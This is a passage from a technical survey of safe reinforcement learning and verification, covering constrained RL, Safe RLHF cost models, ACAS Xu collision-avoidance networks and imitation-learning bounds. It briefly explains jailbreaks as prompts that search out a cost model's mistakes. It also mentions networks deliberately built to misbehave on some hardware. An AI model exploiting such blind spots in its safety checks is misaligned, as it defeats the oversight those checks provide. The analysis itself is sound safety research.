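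In tests, CPO kept the cost close to its limit for a simulated point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid with 102 state variables, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot the limit. The bound gave no useful guarantee at such settings, but it had led to a reasonable algorithm.

### Safety Gym

In 2019, the ranking reversed on a harder benchmark, Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It has 18 simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards, and the layout changes at the start of every run. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run.

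The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the limit. A violation of 0 means the final policies met the limit, and 1 means they exceeded it by as much as PPO's did. TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO builds on.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.026 |
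| TRPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.33 | 0.018 |

CPO, the method with a bound for each update, exceeded the limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues attribute this to its approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the ones in the original tests. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO's violation was 1.07, slightly worse than ignoring the limit. The Lagrangian methods, which give no guarantee for intermediate policies, ended close to the limit but lost most of the reward. With the four-legged robot, they learned to do almost nothing useful.

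The comparison is a little unfair to CPO because Ray and colleagues left out the learned risk predictor. They also tuned each algorithm by hand and ran only three random seeds per task, so the figures describe these 2019 implementations rather than the best each method can do.

The table also covers only violations at the end of training. Ray and colleagues point out that a learner with no model of the environment and no stored experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. That doesn't matter for a simulated robot, but a delivery robot on a pavement would be learning from real collisions.

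### What survives in continuous problems

The Lagrangian method lacks guarantees during training, but it has some theoretical support. For any non-negative multiplier, the highest achievable value of *L* is at least as high as the best reward within the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds may still exceed that reward, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the gap is zero, searching over multipliers gives the best reward within the limit. The gap is zero for the warehouse robot, since at a multiplier of 1.52 the best value of *L* is 0.983, the same value the linear program found.

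*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is also zero when states and actions are continuous, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit. The proof does not need a finite set of states. It relies on the fact that, for any two policies, a third has an occupation measure halfway between theirs, and therefore an expected reward and cost halfway between theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, so each point on the curve maximises expected reward minus some fixed multiple of expected cost.

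A neural network can't represent every policy, so a gap reappears. Suppose that for every policy the network can match the action probabilities to within ε in *every* state. Paternain and colleagues show that the solution found by pricing then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$(B_0+\lambda B)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and *B* bound the reward and the cost per step, and λ is the right price for a slightly tightened limit. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99, both bounds at 1 and a price of 1, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. That is a useful bound, and it grows only in proportion to the horizon, not to its square.

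The Lagrange multiplier isn't always 1, though, and can be large when even the safest policy barely meets the limit. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, prove that it is at most 1/(ζ(1−γ)), where ζ is the gap between the safest policy's expected cost and the limit. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 1, this bound is 100, and a multiplier that large could mean a loss of 101.

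Using the result also requires solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem almost perfectly for each weight placed on the cost. Paternain and colleagues assume that a learning algorithm can do this. They concede that the networks in common use mostly output only the mean of a distribution over actions, sometimes with its variance, and so can't approximate every policy.

A zero duality gap concerns only the value of the solution, so even the right Lagrange multiplier doesn't ensure that the running policy is acceptable. At a multiplier of 1.52, always retreating and always working on the ledge are equally good for the warehouse robot, yet one of them has an expected cost more than twice the limit.

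The result, which extends from finite to continuous problems, also breaks when the designers are unsure of the dynamics and want the limit to hold in the worst case. Almost every real robot faces such uncertainty. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which a transition probability lies in an interval, and the duality gap is positive unless that interval is a single point. The halfway argument fails here because it needs a single set of transition probabilities, and the worst case may differ from one policy to the next.

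Jain and colleagues bound the violation itself for agents that estimate values with a linear formula of *d* features. After *T* rounds of training, and ignoring sampling errors, the average violation is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}}+\frac{\epsilon_b\sqrt{d}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term shrinks to zero with training, but the second remains because $\epsilon_b$ is the error left with the best possible weights. If $\epsilon_b$ = 0.01, *d* = 100 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 0.01 × 10 / 0.01 = 10, on a scale that ends at 100. With the constants that the order-of-magnitude formula leaves out, it is about 44. The bound still rules out some costs, but it gives little assurance to someone who set a limit of 5.

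The theorem also requires the features to fit the values of every policy, for every pair of state and action, to within a uniform error $\epsilon_b$. The learner must be able to start trial runs from a chosen set of up to *d*(*d*+1)/2 such pairs, which is 5,050 for 100 features. That is easy in a simulator and usually impossible elsewhere. The theorem compares the limit with the average cost over all rounds, so cautious rounds can cancel out dangerous ones. Still, Jain and colleagues improved on earlier bounds for this setting, which contain a factor that can be infinite.

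### Language models: a limit on a learned score

For a language model that writes a single reply, we know the dynamics exactly, which removes one of the usual difficulties. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with the token added. But we don't have the cost, since no formula measures how harmful a reply is.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) learns the cost from human judgements. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people prefer and the language model is then trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness judgements were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements to train a cost model, along with labels marking each reply as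 safe or harmful under 14 categories of harm. The cost model classifies a reply as harmful if its cost is above zero.

Safe RLHF first requires every reply the model might give to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, it then limits the expected cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier. Safe replies have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of zero although a tenth of the replies are harmful. A stricter limit makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

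The limit therefore applies to the average of a neural network's scores. Dai and colleagues compared such scores with crowdworkers' labels of safe and harmful. On test data, their cost models matched the labels for 96 percent of replies in the first round of training, 85 percent in the second and 86 percent in the third. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds also reached 86 percent, and its ranking of which of two replies was more harmful matched people's 70 percent of the time. People's judgements are also an imperfect standard, as the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety in only 67 percent of cases.

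In practice, the method cut the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53 percent for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.5 percent after three rounds. GPT-4, which had no part in the training signal, also rated the final model as much less harmful. These figures are better evidence of safety than the constraint is, because they don't rely on the cost model. But they cover only single replies, not longer conversations, and one set of test prompts, which Dai and colleagues put together.

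Later methods mostly change how they enforce the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training, with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which handles images as well as text, uses a moving average of the cost model's output to decide whether the model being trained is within its limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a reply as safe if its cost is at most zero, so a harmful reply that the cost model wrongly scores at or below zero counts as safe, not as an error.

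*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model is generating text, without changing the model's weights. It also describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. Such a guarantee can account for the uncertainty from testing on a finite sample, but it can't correct a cost model that gives harmful text a low score, since more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

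*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim. Its method, InferenceGuard, is meant to produce safe replies with a probability approaching one. It gives each reply a cost budget and adds the remaining budget to the state, much as the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tracks a violation budget. Once the budget has run out, the penalty is infinite. This leads almost immediately to the theorem that an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty has zero probability of exceeding the budget.

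This solves the problem of averages, because the limit now applies to each reply. But the theorem is about an optimal policy, which the program doesn't compute. The program replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, samples a limited number of continuations from the unchanged language model, and keeps the ones that score best. It can compute some of these scores with a small network that predicts whether the budget will last. If every sample is bad, the program can only keep bad ones. With Alpaca-7B, 91 percent of the replies stayed within the budget, whereas under the theorem an optimal policy would almost never exceed it. With Beaver-v3, which Dai and colleagues had already trained for safety, 100 percent stayed within it.

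Both percentages come from the cost model of Dai and colleagues, which also guides the search. They therefore measure how well the search works, and a person might judge the replies differently. The cost model's 86 percent agreement with crowdworkers was measured on ordinary test replies, so it doesn't show how large that difference would be. InferenceGuard picks replies partly because their cost is low, which favours those whose harm the cost model underestimates. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks to future work. These are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and their writers deliberately search for the cost model's mistakes.

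## Aircraft collision avoidance: from a lookup table to neural networks

The agents in Safety Gym learned everything by trial and error, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble came from using a neural network instead of a table. Aircraft collision avoidance makes the comparison easier. Engineers first solved an MDP for ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, and stored the solution in a table. Researchers then trained neural networks to copy the table.

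### A table of scores

The US Federal Aviation Administration started developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry. The ACAS Xa version gives pilots instructions to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also give instructions to turn.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the lookup table used to choose turn advisories. Each state consists of seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means that no manoeuvre is necessary. The table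 holds a score for each of these five advisories at each of the 120 million points on a grid over the seven quantities.

The designers computed the scores by dynamic programming. This method works backwards, scoring an action by its immediate reward plus the average of the best scores available in the states that may follow. A near collision has a large negative reward. An alert has a small one, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. If a near collision subtracted 10,000 points and an alert subtracted 1, the best policy would be to alert only when doing so reduced the chance of a near collision by at least 1 in 10,000.

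The table is therefore optimal for a model that trades safety against interruptions and replaces continuous flight with jumps between grid points. The goal, however, is to keep real aircraft from colliding. No system can guarantee this in every state, since two aircraft may already be too close to escape, so the question is whether the table gives safe advice wherever safe advice exists.

### Checking the table against continuous flight

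Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied ACAS Xa in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which an aircraft cannot collide if its pilot follows the advisory.

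In the model, a pilot told to "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest permitted climb traces a parabola followed by a straight line, and every other permitted path lies above it. If the intruder always stays beside or below the collision zone around the slowest path, no permitted response leads to a collision. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with a theorem prover, modelling the motion with differential equations instead of a grid.

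They then compared the safe regions with the table at all 648 billion of its grid points. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table's advisory lay outside its safe region in 2.3 percent of states, or about 15 billion, even though another advisory would have been safe.

Most of these states are less dangerous than the count suggests, because the model assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, while ACAS X can issue a new one every second. A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016), allowed for one later correction. Between 32 million and 899 million states still failed, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot reacts. Not all of these states lead to collisions, because the safe regions are conservative.

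Some of the advice was plainly bad, though. In one case, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, and the two aircraft are closing at 200 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is descending at 1,500. If neither pilot reacts, they pass 20 seconds later, about 560 feet apart vertically. The lookup table, which involves no neural network, advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after rising about 70 feet, and the intruder descends to within about 30 feet of the same height. Unless a later advisory corrects the first, ACAS X has created the collision. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was working on a fix.

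This check covered only grid points. ACAS Xa interpolates the scores between them, which can produce an advisory that is best at none of the surrounding points. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between the points, A and B each score 5 and C still scores 6, so ACAS Xa picks C. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

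### Forty-five networks

Dynamic programming produced a table of scores for ACAS Xu that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points in regions where the scores change little reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers had only about 120 megabytes available. Julian and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks that need 2.4 megabytes. The best-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons.

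When two advisories score almost the same, a small error in a score can change the advice. Networks trained to minimise squared error gave the table's advisory in only 72 to 74 percent of the states that called for a turn. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased agreement to between 90 and 94 percent. In simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the networks' smoothness, since the table jumped from one grid point's advice to the next.

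*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) later tested five of the 45 networks against the full tables, with much less favourable results. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of "clear of conflict" states, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states that called for a turn. Part of this gap may arise because the networks copy an early prototype, while the tables in the comparison have a finer grid, with about 450 million points in total. Either way, overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because most states need no turn and a high average can hide frequent errors in the states where the system is needed.

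### One output or the whole flight

These networks became the standard test for neural-network verification, which attempts to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range. One property requires the network to command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Since the range contains infinitely many inputs, testing them one at a time can't prove that the property holds.

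Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which neurons output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that a solver can check exactly. But 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Good verifiers rule out most of them in large groups, though the problem is NP-complete and the worst case remains exponential. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the 45 networks, with ten properties and 186 checks. Some of the checks originally took days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

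Such a proof is open-loop, meaning it covers one run of the network. A closed-loop proof covers the cycle in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network runs again on the new state. A network that switched between ordering left and right turns every second would satisfy the property about intruders straight ahead, but the aircraft would barely leave its course. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that most methods address the open-loop problem and that the closed-loop problem is often even harder.

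A well-chosen open-loop property can imply closed-loop safety. If a theorem about continuous flight establishes that advisories within certain safe regions prevent collisions, it is enough to prove that the network's advisories always stay within those regions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this method to a network that gives vertical advisories. Some advisories passed the check, but others failed, including a reversal from a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more to a descent at the same rate.

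### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety for the 45 networks. They assumed conditions that favour the system, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carrying the system keeps a constant speed and carries out each turn exactly and immediately. A real system has to handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

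Their method, like the construction of a shield, works backwards from the forbidden states. Here the controller is already fixed, so the question is whether its own choices can lead to a collision. To keep the search finite, Bak and Tran round the state before passing it to the network, at first to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees of heading. The collision zone then consists of 4 squares. With 11 speed ranges for the aircraft carrying the system, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 vertical cases (level flight, or one aircraft climbing or descending towards the other's altitude), the number of starting sets is

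$$4\times 11\times 12\times 240\times 5\times 2=1{,}267{,}200.$$

For each set, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It can do this exactly because the equations of motion are linear while an advisory is in force. It then runs the network on every rounded state in this earlier set and keeps those in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no states are left, which proves that those collisions can't happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. At that distance the system isn't yet active, so the program has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

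Rounding changes the system slightly, so a collision in the rounded version might not occur in the original. Bak and Tran replay each collision they find with the original networks, and if it disappears, they halve the rounding step and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a safety proof for some rounded system or with a real collision in the original.

Finding a collision usually took less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without rounding. In one, the networks issue a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an explicit "do not turn" advisory. The most worrying case is a tail chase. A fast intruder approaches from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks' advisories turn the slower aircraft back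 into danger.

Another collision occurs at the end of a 159-second encounter. Seconds earlier, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

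They searched the networks, not the original table, so we can't tell from their result how many of these collisions the compression introduced. Given what Jeannin and colleagues found in the ACAS Xa table, we can't safely assume that the ACAS Xu table was free of them.

Random simulation would probably have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions and repeated this a hundred times for each vertical case.

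| | Level flight | Closing vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million random runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, random runs (ft/s) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, backward search (ft/s) | 882 | 964 |

At 0.07 collisions per batch, more than nine in ten batches would contain no collisions. Simulation can still measure how often collisions happen, and here they were rare. Comparing the number of collisions with and without the system is also useful, and evaluations of such systems commonly do this. But a system can score well on this comparison even if it causes a few new collisions, as in the tail chase, because it prevents many others.

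After the full proof failed, Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft carrying the system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, because many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. With positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. When they lowered the minimum speed to 950 feet per second, collisions reappeared, including one at 964 feet per second in the original, unrounded system.

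The proved range has little practical value because almost all of it lies above the maximum ground speed in the current ACAS X standards. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives that maximum as 600 knots, and 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots.

Closed-loop proofs succeed on smaller problems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) obtained safety guarantees for simplified, open-source versions of the two systems. In the horizontal one, each aircraft had one fixed speed, and the analysis still took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, again with rounded inputs. Newer tools handle other kinds of controller, but still small ones. One benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has a 220-neuron network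 controlling a system with 12 state variables, and the property covers 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

### Turning the network back into a table

Rounding can be built into the system itself to make the analysis easier. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) put a layer in front of the network that moves every input to the nearest grid point. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so any open-loop property can be checked by running the network on all of them. The original training data were unavailable for regulatory reasons, so they trained their own networks on a table from modified open-source code. One network had 860,672 possible inputs, and running all of them took less than a second. On a larger network, a conventional verifier needed 171 seconds to check a single property that covered only 60 of those inputs.

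This gives up the smoothness that Julian and colleagues credited for the networks' good results in simulation. It also works only with few inputs, which rules out systems like the race car with its 45 sensor readings. The aircraft still moves continuously, so a closed-loop proof has to follow every position that rounds to the same grid point, as Bak and Tran's does.

A Safety Net, the design that Christensen and colleagues study, keeps part of the table alongside the network. After training, a program runs the network at every grid point and stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point, looks there for a stored correction, and uses the network only if there is none. The combined system therefore has zero uniform error on the grid, whatever the network's average error, though a less accurate network needs a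 longer list of corrections.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for the simplified open-source systems. For horizontal advisories, the networks were right at 99.65 percent of grid points, and the whole system takes 4.8 megabytes. For vertical advisories, they were right at 97.77 percent, but the grid is so much larger that the corrections fill 221 of the system's 223 megabytes. A full version of ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each of these horizontal networks, so its Safety Net would be considerably larger.

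The guarantee is that the system agrees with the table. If the table advises a pilot to stop climbing into the path of an intruder, the Safety Net will always give the same advice. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the specification, which suits a certification process that checks whether software meets its specification but doesn't address whether the specification is right.

Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the bits that encode each grid point, with identical branches merged. It can be small because large regions of the table share the same advisory. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, with no errors.

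The diagrams save some of their space by storing only the final advisories and leaving out the scores, which ACAS Xu uses in two situations. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each of them before choosing an advisory, and when its sensors are uncertain, it averages scores over several possible states. The diagrams cannot support either calculation, and neither can the networks in Safety Nets, which learn only which advisory is best. For a single intruder with a known position, though, the diagrams solve the storage problem exactly, which removes the original reason for using a network.

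Because the diagrams match the tables exactly, Boniol and colleagues could test the ten benchmark properties on the tables. Four failed on at least one table, although earlier work had verified properties from this list on some of the networks. A faithful copy of the table would therefore fail some of the tests researchers have used to judge the networks. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the list of properties should be the standard.

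### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The order of the additions inside a network can therefore change its output.

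*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) uses floating-point errors to construct inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier has supposedly proved. In a collision avoidance network, errors this small would change the advice only when two scores are almost equal. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how someone who can alter the network can do far more damage, by building one that behaves normally on one computer but gives the wrong answer for most inputs on another that adds the same numbers in a different order. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because the proof would still cover a different calculation from the one the deployed system performs.

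The decision diagrams avoid this problem because looking up an advisory requires only tests on bits. Jia and Rinard avoid it by running every possible rounded input through the same program the aircraft will use. Their result holds as long as the aircraft's computer always performs the additions in the same order.

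## Imitating a safe expert: discrete and continuous actions compared

The collision avoidance networks copied a table that gave the right answer at every grid point. Most imitators have only recordings of an expert at work, which cover just the situations the expert got into.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use such recordings. It splits them into pairs of what the expert observed and what the expert then did, and trains a policy to predict the action from the observation. This is appealing for safety because nobody has to write down a reward, a cost or a list of forbidden states, and a perfect copy of a driver who never hits anyone will never hit anyone. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) formalises this idea with an imitator that queries the demonstrator when it is uncertain. The paper bounds the probability of events that would have been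 unlikely with the demonstrator in control.

Critics often object that imitation limits what an agent can do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Real imitators copy imperfectly, so their safety depends on how much harm a small copying error can do.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose a task lasts *H* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the imitator picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert would have reached, and ε still applies. Over *H* steps, the chance of any mistake is therefore at most ε*H*. After a mistake, the imitator may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every remaining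 step costs 1. The extra cost is then at most

$$\epsilon H\times H=\epsilon H^2.$$

As in the simulation lemma, the bound grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon allows both more chances to make a mistake and more time to incur cost after one. With ε = 0.0001, the extra cost is at most 0.25 over 50 steps and 4 over 200. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound is tight, since the cost does grow quadratically in some problems.

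In their remedy, DAgger, the imitator acts, the expert says what it would do in the states the imitator reaches, and the imitator is retrained with those answers added to its data. The bound becomes *uH*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own states and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the loss grows only in proportion to *H*. However, the imitator has to make its mistakes, in a simulator or in the world, before the expert can correct them.

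Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, improve the bound without any such interaction. They train with the log loss, which penalises the imitator by the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, this scores the whole sequence of actions. The proof accordingly bounds the share of runs that contain any mistake, rather than the number of mistakes. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set Π of candidate policies, then with probability at least 1−δ the loss after *n* demonstrations is at most

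$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward in a run. The horizon doesn't appear. If the only reward is a single point for finishing the task, a longer task is no harder to imitate. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *H* and the loss grows linearly.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the loss is at most 1.4 percent of *R*. But a neural network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. If we count each as a candidate, the bound is vacuous below about 89 million demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also prove versions for infinite sets of policies that avoid this crude count. For policies that are linear in *d* features, for instance, a term of order *d* replaces the logarithm.

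The bound also requires one of the candidates to match the expert exactly. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that failures of this requirement may be a more fundamental reason than a shortage of data for errors growing with the horizon. The policy must also share its parameters across time steps, as nearly all policies do in practice. Learning a separate policy for each step brings back the quadratic dependence on the horizon.

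### Almost right every time

These proofs allow many states, but they require an imitator that usually picks *exactly* the expert's action. If the expert turns the steering wheel by 12.4 degrees and the imitator turns it by 12.397, that counts as a mistake. With continuous actions, ε is therefore close to 1, and the bound of *H*² exceeds the largest possible loss, *H*.

With continuous actions, more data can reduce a learner's error without making an exact match any more likely. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that must recover a function on [0, 1] from *n* exact samples. If the function's slope is at most 1, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, but in the worst case the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The bound of Foster and colleagues fails for the same reason. Rounding actions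 to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error remains.

The natural alternative is to measure how far the imitator's action is from the expert's. The guarantee then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance fades by a constant factor at each step. If the imitator and its environment together form such a system, the imitator does worse than the expert by at most a constant times the copying error. But the recordings show only that the expert keeps the system stable, and a slightly different policy may not.

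### Two environments that look the same

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong even under favourable conditions. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning its action changes gradually with the state. The environment is also deterministic and smooth, and it is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. But the learner doesn't know the dynamics and sees only the recordings.

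The construction centers on two environments, A and B, whose states have two coordinates. In the recordings, the first coordinate, called the drift here, stays at zero while the expert deals with the second. The recordings are the same in both environments and never show how the expert would react to drift.

With one choice of constants, an imitator that copies the expert's handling of the second coordinate multiplies any drift at each step by

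$$1.4+a\ \text{ in A},\qquad a-0.9\ \text{ in B},$$

where *a* is the strength of its own reaction to drift. The expert uses *a* = −1.4 in A and *a* = 0.9 in B, and so removes drift in one step. An imitator that doesn't know which environment it is in can do no better than *a* = −0.25, which makes the drift 15 percent larger at every step in both. After 50 steps, it has grown more than a thousandfold. Doing nothing would be safe in either environment, because in A the second coordinate then keeps the drift in check. But the expert's actions cancel that effect, and an imitator that does nothing isn't copying the expert.

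The full construction also needs an initial error to start the drift, so half the runs begin in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve that no learner can recover exactly from *n* samples. The resulting small error pushes the imitator into states it wasn't trained on, and its actions there make the error larger.

The resulting theorem gives a family of problems in which a learner can make the copying error on the expert's own states as small as some $\epsilon_n$. Yet for every algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, there is at least one problem in the family where the extra cost when the imitator acts is at least of the order of $1.05^H\epsilon_n$, up to a fixed ceiling. A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the present state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. These algorithms can use behaviour cloning or offline reinforcement learning, which learns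 from recorded data and may use the costs as well.

If the environment may be unstable when left alone, the factor rises to 2^*H* and now applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, even if its policy is random or remembers the past. This version requires a state with at least 37 variables for a horizon of 50 and 48 for a horizon of 200.

| Factor multiplying the copying error | *H* = 50 | *H* = 200 |
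|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, *H*² | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| Continuous, stable environment, 1.05^*H* | 11.5 | 17,300 |
| Continuous, unstable environment, 2^*H* | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^60 |

In the stable case, the exponential is still smaller than *H*² at both horizons. It overtakes *H*² at 222 steps, which is 22 seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first gives the most that can be lost and the others give, up to constants and the ceiling, the least that will be lost on some problem. The copying error is also a probability in the first row and a distance in the others.

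The effect of better copying shows the difference more clearly. With discrete actions, halving the copying error lets a task run 41 percent longer for the same bound on the loss. With continuous actions, it adds 14 steps in the stable case and one in the unstable case.

### What restores the bound

A policy that isn't simple can avoid the failure in this construction. If the imitator alternates between *a* = −1.4 and *a* = 0.9, one of the two values removes the drift, though the other may first multiply it by 2.3. Choosing between them at random also removes the drift with high probability after a few steps. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on their construction and found that ordinary cloning performed worse and worse in use, even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point,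 did better. Purely random actions did better still, because the environment is stable unless a policy reacts to it in the wrong way.

Robotics engineers already use a remedy called action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them out before observing the environment again. During a chunk, the imitator can't react to its own errors, so in a stable environment they have time to shrink. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that with long enough chunks, the imitator's error when it acts is at most a constant times its error in copying the expert, whatever the horizon. They assume that the environment is stable when left alone, and that the imitator would be stable in the environment its predictions imply.

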